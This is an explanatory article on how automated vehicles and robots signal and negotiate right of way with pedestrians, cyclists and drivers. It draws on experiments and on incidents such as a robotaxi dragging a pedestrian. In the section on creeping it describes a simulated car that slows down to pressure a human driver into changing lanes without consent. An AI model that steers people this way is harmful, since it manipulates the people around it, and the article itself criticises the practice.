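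The study was small, and it looked at whether drivers were paying attention, which is a simpler question than what a pedestrian meant by a wave. The most useful detail for other agents may be that the car backed up, because a probe is only safe if the agent can undo it.

A creep also has to be large enough for people to notice. Vice describes an example from *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), an analysis of online videos of self-driving and partly automated cars. A Google car tried to creep into a four-way stop but moved so little that the other driver didn't realize what it was trying to do.

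The main objection to creeping is that it can pressure people. If a pedestrian steps back when an agent creeps towards her, perhaps she meant to let it go first, or perhaps she was about to cross and got scared. The two look the same on camera, so an agent could frighten her into stepping back and then treat that as a sign that she meant to yield. Sadigh and colleagues accept that people may not like being probed, and that a cautious driver may become more aggressive in response.

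The same methods can also be used to deliberately influence what people do. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car on a two-lane road tests how fast a human driver wants to go. If the driver wants to go fast, the car slows down in front of them until they change lanes, then makes room for them. This may help traffic, but the driver hasn't agreed to it. It is worse for a heavy machine to do something similar to a pedestrian, who has no car around her for protection.

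The objection doesn't rule out creeping, since human drivers creep too, but it does suggest some limits. An agent should creep only if the person is facing it, and should stop while it is still farther from them than its stopping distance. It should never creep towards someone already in its path. If the person steps back sharply, the agent should treat that as fright and stop. If the person doesn't react, they may not have noticed it moving. A blind pedestrian may not hear a quiet electric car edge forward, for example, so the car can't infer what she wants from the fact that she is standing still.

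### Asking a remote operator

An agent can also ask a remote human operator for help. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that driverless vehicles are generally set up to stop when unsure and ask for remote assistance. This works best when the problem lasts longer than the wait for a reply, as with a blocked street. A wave lasts a second or two, so it is usually over before an operator can look at the video.

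The operator can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo taxi in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

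Every company in a US Senate inquiry into remote assistance claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from these operators. Senator Markey's office, which ran the inquiry, thinks the school bus case casts doubt on this claim. The office also found that the delay between vehicle and operator varied by company, which suggests that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe.

Remote help can also break down when many agents ask for it at once. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but their requests came so close together that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers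 added to the jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, and warns about robotaxis losing contact with their remote helpers.

In an invented example, 40 operators each take 15 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 160 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, 400 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another two and a half minutes. A team that chose the number of operators for an average day would have far too few on the busiest day.

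Clearing the cars afterwards is hard too. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. Operators may then have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' own software had failed. Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they ask for help less often and cross these junctions more decisively.

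### Waiting, creeping, withdrawing or asking

The car that met the family could also have withdrawn its offer to let them cross, which it had in effect made by stopping. Both adults had refused the offer by waving the car on, so within a second or two it could have crept forward and, if they stayed back, gone. It should have done this only while they were standing still. Once they started walking, they had accepted the offer after all, and the car had to let them cross.

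| Action | When it fits | Sign that it has gone wrong | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | p is too high for creeping, or someone is already in the agent's path | People start and stop, wave again or look puzzled | Check whether they are refusing the offer, and withdraw it if they are |
| Creep | p is low enough, and the person is facing the agent | She jumps back, moves forward or doesn't seem to notice | Stop, and back up if there is room |
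| Withdraw the offer | The person has clearly refused it and is standing still | She starts to cross as the agent moves | Stop, and stay stopped until she is clear |
| Ask a remote operator | The agent doesn't understand the situation, and it will last longer than the reply takes | The reply comes late, or conflicts with what the sensors still detect | Stay stopped if that is safe, and ask again |

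An agent can combine these options. When it asks an operator for help, it is also waiting, and people nearby will react to the wait even before the operator answers. The agent should therefore keep checking whether they have begun to treat its stop as an offer.

### When to commit

An approaching agent can delay its choice only while it still has room to stop. With the same delay and braking as in the faster example above, a car at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop. If it is closer than that to a pedestrian and hasn't started to brake, it can't stop before reaching her. Slowing down early gives it more time to choose, but she may take the braking as a sign that it will yield. If she does, yielding is usually the better choice.

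An agent commits by choosing an action that the other person can rely on, and sticking with it while she does. An agent that has committed to going must still brake if somebody steps out in front of it. Braking may annoy the drivers behind, and one may even hit it from behind, but it gives the person in front a chance to get clear.

Changing from waiting to going is much more dangerous, since people may have stepped out because the agent was waiting. Just after the adults waved, the family was presumably unlikely to cross, so the car could have moved fairly safely. Instead it waited, then moved when they stepped off the kerb and were almost certain to cross.

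An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how badly a restart can go. According to Brown's essay, a car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi detected a collision and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over to avoid causing a further hazard, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (six metres). Pulling over is often sensible after a stop in traffic, but the robotaxi needed to locate the pedestrian before moving.

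Rules for automated vehicles cover stopping in more detail than starting again. When a vehicle can no longer handle the driving, regulations require it to reach a stable, low-risk state, called a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that the rules lack details on how to end the standstill. They explain that the remote operator must therefore understand the situation and decide whether staying put is more acceptable than moving again.

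A team can make restarts safer by requiring more confidence to set off than to stay stopped. If p flickers between 0.8% and 1.2% several times a second, as crossing predictions sometimes do, an agent that compares every new value with the 1% threshold will keep starting and stopping. Engineers avoid this by using two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. For example, the agent might set off only after p has stayed below 0.5% for a full second, but stop as soon as it rises above 1%.

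Once someone has accepted the agent's offer to let them cross, the agent should wait until they are clear of its path. A fixed timer would be a bad way to decide when to go, because crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes about three seconds at a normal walking pace of 1.2 metres per second, but someone with a walking frame may need three times as long.

If the agent and another driver start at the same moment, the agent should stop and let the other go. If the other driver also stops and waves it on, the agent can change its decision once and go. Yielding won't work if the other vehicle is an agent following the same rule, because both will wait. And if both are set to try again after exactly two seconds, they will start together every time. Giving each a slightly different, random delay would usually let one of them go first.

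## Showing intention through movement

After an agent decides whether to go or wait, the people around it need to know which it chose. People already judge what human drivers will do mostly by their speed, position and braking. An agent can't wave, but it can show much of what it is about to do through these same cues, provided people are close enough to see them change.

### A car with no visible driver

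In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested how people cope with a car that has no visible driver and no special display. They hid a driver inside a car-seat costume made of wire mesh and papier-mâché. The driver looked out through black fabric and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The team added dummy sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". *Ghost driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the first trials, the disguise convinced more than 80% of participants that the car was driving itself.

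The 2016 study had 67 participants at two places on the Stanford campus, a car park exit that crosses a pavement and a roundabout busy with cyclists. On the first day, the driver approached cautiously. On the second, the driver came faster, stopped later, and then briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, but they got past the car smoothly except when it moved into the crossing as they were about to step out.

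But a person was still driving, and presumably braked much as other drivers do. People can evidently cope without seeing a driver, but they may cope less well with software that brakes in unfamiliar ways. Lee and Domeyer describe a later German study by Harkin and colleagues that used a similar disguise at a junction with traffic lights. Pedestrians and cyclists looked at the seemingly driverless car more often than at an ordinary one, and started to cross sooner. Only 18.7% identified it as automated.

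### When to brake and how hard

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a stops in a distance of v² ÷ 2a and a time of v ÷ a. The table gives both for 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second.

| | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 48 m | 24 m |
| Time from first braking to standstill | 6.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Distance left when the car has lost 10 km/h | 31 m | 15 m |

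If two cars travelling at 50 km/h stop at the same crossing, the one that brakes gently has to start braking 24 metres farther back, or 1.7 seconds earlier. It slows down for twice as long, so a pedestrian has more time to see that it is yielding, but it reaches the crossing 1.7 seconds later.

Gentle braking is harder to see, which shortens that head start. Suppose a pedestrian notices the braking only once the car has slowed by 10 km/h. That takes 1.4 seconds at the gentler rate and 0.7 seconds at the harder one, so the head start shrinks to about one second. But she still notices it when the car is 31 metres away instead of 15.

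Braking early can also make a stop unnecessary, so that nobody has to work out why the car has stopped. The car in the example crossing was about 70 metres and five seconds away when the woman first looked at it. Suppose it starts braking then, at only 1.3 m/s², and she steps out three seconds later and takes another three to clear its lane. When she is out of its path, the car is still nearly 10 metres away and moving at 22 km/h.

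Experiments can test whether pedestrians act on such differences. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians, and each pair met 40 times in linked simulators. The researchers told both people to imagine being late for an important meeting, so each had a reason to go first. The pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop at a beep, which sounded when the car was between three and seven seconds away. Some of these encounters took place at a zebra crossing.

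When the gap was five seconds or less, most drivers either kept their speed or braked at an average of about 2.6 to 3.6 m/s², and few braked more gently. Pedestrians crossed first mainly when the car either slowed very slightly, with its hardest braking about 72 metres away, or braked at about 2.9 m/s², with its hardest braking about 22 metres away. If the braking was late and slight, the car usually went first.

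The early, slight braking probably influenced pedestrians less than this suggests. Slowing at 0.18 m/s², the typical rate in those cases, takes only 2 km/h off a car's speed in three seconds, which hardly anyone would notice. A car 72 metres away was also more than five seconds away, so many pedestrians may have crossed because they saw they had time. Yang and colleagues accounted for the time gap in their statistical model and still found that pedestrians were more likely to cross when cars braked harder and earlier. But they accept that cars could sometimes have braked because a pedestrian stepped out.

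An agent that means to yield should therefore avoid braking late and slightly, since pedestrians in the study mostly didn't take this as an offer to let them go first. It may not need to know much about the individual. *Who goes first?*, an analysis of the same experiment by Kalantari and colleagues (2023), found that movement affected who went first at unmarked crossings more than traits such as sensation seeking did. The linked simulators also seem to reproduce street behaviour reasonably well. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* compared this kind of experiment with recordings from similar places in the same British city and found similar nonverbal behaviour in both.

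Large vehicles may need to yield more obviously than smaller ones. In *Gentlemen on the Road*, Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2020) had 37 people cross virtual Korean streets in front of vehicles travelling at up to 19 km/h. With a large vehicle, people took 8.5 seconds on average to cross when it braked sharply and 9.7 seconds when it braked gently. With a medium-sized one, the times were 9.0 and 9.1 seconds. Individual times varied by several seconds, so the evidence is tentative, but designers of shuttle buses could easily test the idea.

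### Position in the lane

The sideways shifts that Yang and colleagues found were small. Cars moved 0.24 metres away from the pedestrian's side when the pedestrian didn't cross, and 0.15 metres away when the pedestrian did. Yielding drivers moved "towards" pedestrians only relative to drivers who didn't yield, by nine centimetres.

Yang and colleagues think drivers may be carrying over a habit from walking. When two walkers' paths cross, the one who gives way usually shifts to pass behind the other. A pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb has the kerb behind her, so a yielding driver with the same habit would stay closer to the kerb. Drivers who mean to pass may also move away from the kerb just to leave more clearance, but some do it as a signal. In a survey by Fuest and colleagues that the paper cites, 58% said they moved towards the middle of the road to show that they weren't going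 to yield.

This nine-centimetre shift is probably too small for anyone to notice from 30 metres away. An agent could make a larger one, but it would have to watch for oncoming traffic when moving out and for cyclists when moving in. Sideways position therefore seems useful mainly as support for braking, and the agent should at least avoid giving conflicting signals by swerving away from someone it is slowing down for.

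### Changes people can't see

*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 ways for a car to approach, some deliberately exaggerated or strange. Twenty-two people walked out of a virtual alley and encountered each approach once. In one approach, the car started 163 metres away and slowed from 106 to 40 km/h over eight seconds. Most participants said that cars this fast and far away were moving at a constant speed, whether or not they were. When the car was slower and closer, most participants judged correctly.

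Distance probably also explains a surprising result from *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024). In the study, 30 drivers followed a slow car on a simulated country road and pulled out to see whether they could overtake it. An oncoming car then appeared 240 or 280 metres away. It either kept its speed or gave a "nudge", braking at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for two seconds, then returning to its original speed over the next two. The researchers expected nudges to encourage overtaking, but across more than 3,400 decisions, nudges had no measurable effect on whether drivers overtook or how quickly they decided.

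A small effect is still possible. The results are consistent with the stronger nudge lowering the share of drivers who overtook by about three percentage points, raising it by about seven, or anything in between. Even a seven-point rise would be small, given that the car suddenly slowed by 36 km/h.

The most likely explanation is that the drivers didn't see it. A car 260 metres away looks about 0.4 degrees wide, less than half the width of a little finger at arm's length, and Mohammad and colleagues suspect that the simulator's screen wasn't sharp enough to show subtle changes. In the trials with the slowest oncoming cars, the stronger nudge cut the car's speed from about 40 km/h to about 5 km/h, which drivers would be unlikely to ignore if they saw it.

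Timing may have contributed too. People usually take one to three seconds to decide whether to overtake, and a nudge lasted four seconds, so some drivers had probably decided before it ended. Even the stronger nudge also delayed the moment when the cars would meet by only 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

Another possibility is that drivers saw the car brake and then speed up again, and took this to mean it was no longer yielding. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar nudges worked at closer range. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, 19 drivers in a simulator had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, and brief braking by the car affected their decisions. Mohammad and colleagues give the distance in that experiment as 80 metres. Brief acceleration had no effect, so speeding up seems an ineffective as well as dangerous way to show that an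 agent won't yield.

The null result therefore suggests that movement stops working as a signal somewhere beyond 80 metres, at least for drivers looking at a screen. It doesn't show that people ignore how automated cars move. In half of the trials, drivers believed a person was steering the oncoming car, and this belief made no measurable difference either.

### Legible movement

An agent that brakes early gives up a little time so that people can understand it sooner. Robotics researchers have worked out this trade-off more precisely, using three properties of movement:

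- Efficient movement reaches the goal at the lowest cost, such as the least time, distance or energy.
- Predictable movement is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.
- Legible movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictable movement and legible movement can conflict. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from a wall with two doorways three metres apart, facing the point midway between them, and needs to go through the right-hand one. A straight line is the efficient route and the predictable one, since anyone who knew the goal would expect it. But for the first few metres, someone who didn't know the goal could hardly tell which doorway the robot was heading for. Swinging to the right early and then driving straight at the doorway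 is more legible, because it makes the goal clear much sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer with Bayes' rule. They assume that people expect robots to take low-cost paths, and so judge each possible goal by how wasteful the path would be if that were the goal. In simplified form:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−k × detour)

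The detour is the distance travelled so far plus the shortest remaining distance to that goal, minus the shortest distance there from the start. The number k measures how strongly the observer expects short paths. Suppose the two doorways are equally likely beforehand and k is 5 per metre. If the robot goes straight to the right-hand doorway, the observer is 63% sure that this doorway is its goal after it has moved two metres towards the wall, and 81% sure after four metres. If the robot instead swings over so that it is directly in front of the doorway after four metres, the observer is 80% sure after two metres and 97% sure after four. The swing adds only 16 centimetres to a 10.1-metre journey.

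Efficient movement can also be hard to predict. If a robot saves battery by curving around a carpet, someone who doesn't know that carpet slows it down will find its route odd.

A car could do the equivalent of the early swing by braking harder than necessary at first and then easing off. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 48 metres from the crossing, at 4 m/s² for one second and then at about 1.35 m/s² until it stops there. It slows by the first 10 km/h while still almost 40 metres away. With steady braking at 2 m/s², it would be 31 metres away before it had slowed that much, though it would stop 1.4 seconds sooner. Braking hard early seems promising for agents, but it needs testing with pedestrians.

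Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, showed exaggerated movements to people who were new to robots. Exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to a point, but beyond that people found the movement confusing and became less confident about the goal. Part of the problem is that the model compares only the goals on its list, so it would keep favouring wider swings to the right even when a real observer had begun to wonder whether the robot was going to the coffee machine beside the door. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the planned path may depart from the expected one.

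### What warehouse workers asked for

Amazon's warehouse studies are a useful check on these ideas because the people in them had to work around real robots. In one of the studies in *But Where Are You Going*, 16 people walked around a robot that used lights as turn signals. Participants commented on the robot's movement twice as often as on safety, leaving aside comments about the lights, which the researchers kept asking about. Across the studies, workers wanted robots to drive in straight lines, with few jerks and no sudden reversing.

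When workers acted out a robot meeting someone head-on, they pretended to flash an indicator or waved towards the side they would take. Nobody suggested that the robot should turn early to show where it was going. But they did recommend that robots keep to one side of an aisle, so that anyone coming the other way could tell at once which side to pass on. This makes a robot's movement legible, and also predictable once people know the habit, so legibility and predictability may conflict less where the same people meet the same robots every day.

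Some workers wanted robots to turn their bodies to "look both ways" before entering an intersection. Most groups in one study wanted a robot to stop briefly when it noticed someone, but this could mislead people. When one robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a participant concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, even though the participant didn't know whether it could detect one. These studies were small, and the researchers had not yet tried the workers' suggestions on the robots, so the findings show what people expect to like.

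### Standing still and pulling away

An agent can slow down to show that it's giving way, but this usually doesn't show whom it's giving way to. One of Schmidt's participants met a car that held back and then accelerated into their path, and decided that it had been stopping "for a factor that was not me". Stopping just short of the person it's yielding to may help if other people are farther along the road, but not if two people are facing each other across the road.

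A stopped agent shows even less, because it has no speed left to change. People can judge it only by where it is standing and how long it has been there. Where there is room, the agent can delay stopping. In two of the approaches that Schmidt and colleagues designed to encourage crossing, the car slowed from 20 to 3 km/h in three seconds and then kept rolling. At 3 km/h, a car takes six seconds to cover five metres, and a pedestrian can see it giving way throughout. If the car has to stop, it should probably do so a few metres before the crossing, because a car with its bonnet over the line can easily look as if it's about to go.

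Pulling away is also easy to misread. In another of the virtual encounters, a car standing six metres from the crossing lurched forward and then stopped whenever the participant looked at it or came near the kerb. Some participants thought it was reacting to them, and one thought it was trying to scare them. Others thought it hadn't noticed them at first and had braked when it did. One person trusted it more because it braked.

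An agent that means to go should wait until its path is clear, then pull away slowly and smoothly. At 0.5 m/s², it moves 25 centimetres in the first second and a metre in the first two, which gives people time to react. At 2 m/s², it would move four metres in two seconds. Even a slow start is ambiguous, because it looks the same as creeping forward to find out what someone wants.

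## Showing intention with lights, text and sound

A light can show people whether a car that has started to roll is leaving or only creeping forward. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, fitted a car with a windscreen sign that blinked twice, over two seconds, before the car pulled away. This sign is an external display, which is any light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of an agent that shows people its state or intention. In most experiments, people decide sooner and feel safer when a car has an external display, but in a few they have also crossed when they shouldn't have.

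### What a display can tell people

Most displays give one of four kinds of message, and each depends on something different being true.

| Message | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drives itself | A steady strip of light under the windscreen | The software is in control |
| It has seen someone | A bright segment that moves towards that person's side | The sensors are tracking that person |
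| It is yielding | A slow pulsing light | The agent is giving way and will keep doing so |
| The person should cross | "WALK", or a green crossing projected on the road | The agent will stay put, and nothing else on the road will hit the person |

An agent can ensure that the first three are true, because they concern only its own software, sensors and brakes. Whether advice to cross is safe also depends on road users the agent doesn't control and may not detect, such as a van in the next lane or a cyclist behind it.

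An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how easily a car's display can give pedestrians a potentially unsafe instruction. Their virtual car displayed "WALK" when it yielded, even though a car with a human driver was approaching in the opposite lane at about 25 km/h.

Liu and Hirayama's sign read "not moving" in Japanese instead of giving advice, partly because a company whose car tells people to cross could be liable if something hits them. But the wording was vague, and they point out that someone could think the car had broken down and needed help. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) reports that people in earlier experiments understood "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" more easily than less direct wording. However, an agent is less able to guarantee that such direct instructions are safe to follow.

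### Faster decisions and a greater sense of safety

*Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* tested a wordless display. Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets stood at a kerb and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The approaching car had a thin cyan strip along the bottom of its windscreen. The whole strip glowed faintly if the car was going to drive past. If the car was yielding, one segment brightened and moved towards the pedestrian's side as the car came closer. Half the participants first watched a three-minute video explaining the signals.

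When the car yielded, the strip led people who hadn't watched the video to press the button 0.48 seconds sooner, compared with 1.35 seconds sooner for those who had. The untrained group didn't feel any safer with the strip at first, but by about the seventh encounter it increased their sense of safety as much as it did the trained group's. That's a problem for a new design, since few pedestrians will have watched a video, and a visitor to a city may meet such a car only once or twice.

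The experiment compared the moving segment only with no light, so a plain light might have worked just as well. The strip also never gave a false signal. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026), a second paper on the same experiment, warns that crossing earlier isn't safer in itself. Earlier crossing counts as an improvement here because the car always stopped when the strip brightened and there was no other traffic.

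*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) used busier scenes. Its 40 participants each took a turn as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver in virtual reality. Some scenes had people standing nearby as a visual distraction, and in others someone cut across the participant's path. The automated cars had a cyan band of light on all four sides that pulsed slowly when they yielded, and nobody told the participants what it meant.

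With the band, people rated their safety at 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.64 without it. They also found the task less mentally demanding. These benefits were similar in all three roles and didn't depend measurably on the distractions. What people did varied more:

- Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner. The rules there gave no answer, because three cars had arrived at once and each had to wait for another.
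- Pedestrians showed no measurable change in when they stepped out.
- Cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer to reach the junction, although they had the right of way over the car turning across their path.

The cyclists may have slowed down to work out what the light meant. Without it, they could have just used their right of way. In two of the three kinds of scene, they spent more of their time looking at the automated cars when the cars had the band. Lee and Domeyer describe another study in which cyclists gained less than pedestrians. Brill and colleagues showed people in Britain and Australia pictures of automated vehicles in shared spaces. A display made pedestrians feel more relaxed and secure and more willing to cross, but only made cyclists feel more secure. Displays therefore seem most useful where nobody knows whose turn it is, and can hinder people where the rule is already clear.

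All of Colley and colleagues' participants were between 21 and 30. Every automated car they encountered yielded, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone relies on the light and the car keeps going.

Liu and Hirayama used a real car in an underground car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan. The driver sat on the left, hidden behind mirrored film, and a dummy steering wheel on the right made the car look like an ordinary Japanese car with nobody driving. The 32 participants found the seemingly empty car harder to understand than the same car with a visible driver who waved them across. After the researchers explained and demonstrated the sign, people hesitated about as little as they had with the visible driver. Some of that was probably due to practice, because everyone crossed with the explained sign last, after 15 crossings in front of the same car.

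### When to switch it on

Gwak and colleagues, whose study Lee and Domeyer also summarise, used a driving simulator to test when automated lorries should show other drivers that they are automated. The lorries were merging onto a Japanese motorway in a platoon, a closely spaced convoy. When the display came on at the start of the merge, drivers found it harder to avoid the lorry and made more abrupt lane changes and jerky movements. When it came on 300 metres earlier, they found it easier to avoid the lorry and drove no less safely. A lorry travelling at 80 km/h covers 300 metres in 13.5 seconds, which is enough time to change lanes calmly. A late message can therefore be worse than no message, because it gives people something new to think about when they need to act.

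Signalling earlier isn't always better for pedestrians, though. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of their virtual car with 32 people. One had no display, and another showed its message whenever it was within 25 metres of the pedestrian. The third used the car's and the pedestrian's movements to estimate who meant to go first, and showed a message only if both seemed to be waiting or both seemed to be going. When the car yielded, the average time between people first looking at it and starting to cross was 6.9 seconds with no display, 5.4 seconds with the fixed-distance display and 4.8 seconds with the adaptive one.

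The adaptive display came on in all 32 trials where the car yielded, so in those trials it differed from the fixed-distance display only in timing. When the car didn't yield, it came on in 17 of the 32 trials. In the other 15, people saw a blank display as the car drove past.

People also read meaning into a blank display. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have paid very little attention to displays that don't activate, although an unlit one can discourage people from crossing. If the display is adaptive, a blank display could mean that the car is yielding and has inferred that the pedestrian knows it. It could also mean that the car isn't yielding or the display is broken. A pedestrian can't tell which without watching how the car moves.

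The effect of a light also depends on when the car brakes. In a test with a real vehicle, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues found that people trusted a car more and felt safer when it showed a yielding light and yielded early than when it showed the same light but yielded late.

### When the light and the movement disagree

Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, tested what happens when a display is wrong. *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where the researchers work, describes the experiment. In virtual reality, participants had to cross a road to reach an underground station as a small car or a bus approached from the left. The vehicle had no light, a steady light showing that it was automated, or a pulsing light showing that it would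 give way. Participants used a hand controller to indicate when they would cross.

When the vehicle yielded, the pulsing light led to the earliest crossings and the highest trust for both cars and buses. The steady light made people more confident around buses but less confident around cars.

Lee and Domeyer report that 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely in trials where the vehicle's light pulsed but the vehicle didn't yield. Nobody did when the vehicle had a steady light or no light and didn't yield. With so few participants, the true share of people who would cross unsafely when the light pulsed could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

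Lau and colleagues conclude that people tended to rely on the vehicle's movement when the signals conflicted. That was true of 28 of the 31 people, which suggests that most pedestrians check the light against the braking. But a safety engineer also has to plan for people like the three who didn't. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has a million encounters with pedestrians a day, and in one of every 100,000 a fault makes a car signal that it is yielding when it isn't. That's ten false signals a day. If one person in ten acts on them, somebody steps out in front of a moving car every day. The car would often manage to brake, but a rare fault still matters in a large fleet.

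An agent can give a false signal even when its hardware works. Its planning software may decide to yield, switch on the light, and then reverse that decision because the pedestrian has stopped moving. But she may be about to step out because of the light. An agent should therefore signal that it is yielding only after it has committed to yield, and should treat the light as part of that commitment.

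Designers can also have measured braking trigger the light instead of the software's plan, so that it can't come on while the car is holding its speed. The simplest version is a brake light on the front of the car. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* notes that earlier studies linked front brake lights to a greater sense of safety and, in simulations, to possible reductions in some junction crashes. Such a light would help most with gentle braking, which is harder to see. But it would also come on when the car slowed for a pothole, so it would be no better than the braking itself at showing whom the car was stopping for.

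A display that fails to light up is less dangerous than one that lights up wrongly, but people who have learned to wait for the light will stand at the kerb, unable to tell why the car has stopped.

### Watching the display instead of the road

An accurate display can still put people at risk by drawing their attention away from other traffic. Sun and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how much attention they had paid to the surroundings. When the car yielded, the average rating was 7.3 with no display, 6.3 with the fixed-distance display and 7.0 with the adaptive one.

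In the trials where the automated car didn't yield, Sun and colleagues calculated how far apart in time the pedestrian and the human-driven car would have reached the point where their paths crossed. A smaller gap means a closer call. Without a display, the middle half of these gaps was between about 2 and 5 seconds. With the fixed-distance display it was between 1.4 and 3.8 seconds, and with the adaptive display between 1.7 and 4.5. By this measure, the adaptive display was the safer of the two, as Sun and colleagues say, but the gaps tended to be longest when there was no display.

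Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to solve the problem by linking the displays on several cars. Their 32 participants each physically walked across a virtual two-lane street nine times. The automated car in the near lane always stopped, but the vehicles in the far lane sometimes didn't. In one condition, the cars had no displays. In another, each automated car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped, whatever was happening in the other lane. In the third, the cars shared information, and a single car projected a crossing that stayed red until the far lane was safe too.

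People felt safer with either display than with none. But virtual vehicles hit them 7 times without displays, 10 times with the separate displays and 12 times with the linked ones, always in the far lane. Chance could easily account for differences this small. Nearly half of the 29 collisions happened because people misjudged distance or time, which are harder to judge in a headset, and the virtual cars didn't brake in emergencies. The study therefore doesn't show that displays cause collisions, but people did feel safer without any sign that they were safer, which is a good reason not to judge a display by how safe people say they feel.

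Only three of the collisions came from misreading a display, and all three involved the separate green crossings. Each of these participants thought the green covered the whole street, although it covered only the near lane. One of them had learned about linked displays before the experiment and assumed these were linked too. If one company's green crossing covers both lanes and another company's identical crossing covers only one, people who learn the first system will be in danger around the second.

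Tran and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Mahadevan and colleagues in which some people failed to notice distracted drivers in the next lane after seeing an encouraging display. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee et al., 2024) likewise lists excessive trust in displays, along with misunderstanding, as a cause of unsafe behaviour.

### One message, several readers

A driver who waves at one person usually looks at that person too, but a light on a car is visible to everyone in front of it. If a car pulses its light for a woman on the left-hand kerb, a man on the right-hand kerb may also step out, perhaps after the car has judged that she is out of its way and it can go.

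The moving segment in the cyan strip is meant to solve this, but the experiment had only one pedestrian, so it couldn't test whether the segment works. It will probably be of limited use, because two people standing a metre apart are only about three degrees apart as seen from a car 20 metres away. A segment that moves in steps along a windscreen could probably show which side of the road the car is yielding to, but not which of two people standing side by side.

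People also interpret the same display differently. The designers of the linked displays meant the red crossing to signal that people could start to cross but should be careful. Of the 16 participants who hadn't had the linked system explained to them, six hesitated or didn't want to cross. Seven crossed as usual because the car had stopped and the projection looked like a zebra crossing.

The message can instead go to one person's phone or augmented-reality glasses, which overlay graphics on what the wearer sees. Wilbrink and Oehl combined lights on several automated vehicles with augmented reality and found that the benefits held across different traffic situations. A message sent to glasses can reach the intended person only if they are wearing them, so a car would still need another way to communicate with everyone else.

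Colley et al., in *User Gesticulation With eHMIs on AVs causes Pedestrian Confusion*, point out that a passenger in an automated car may nod in conversation or wave a hand to control a screen. A pedestrian could mistake this for a driver's signal that contradicts the car's external display.

Sound reaches people who can't see a light, including blind pedestrians and anyone looking the other way. Colley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with impaired vision preferred clear speech to other kinds of signal. But everyone within earshot hears the same words. Researchers have tried the spoken message "I'm stopping, you can cross", which also gives advice. The designers assumed that the car would have information about the surrounding traffic, but some participants may have found it hard to trust a message from one car about what others would do. A sentence such as "this car has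 stopped for the person on its left" would avoid advice and make it clearer whom the car had stopped for. It would take about three seconds to say, so it would suit a stationary car better than an approaching one.

Quiet electric cars already have to make an artificial sound at low speed in the European Union and the United States. The sound lets people know that a vehicle is there, but not whether it will yield.

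### Are displays needed at all?

The case for displays is strongest for slow, close encounters. Colley and colleagues point out that a car slowing down may be yielding, being cautious or unsure what to do. A light can show which. In most of the experiments, people decided sooner when a light confirmed that a car was yielding, although Colley and colleagues found this only for drivers. The three-way deadlock those drivers faced is a good example of where a display can help, because movement alone couldn't settle it until somebody took a risk.

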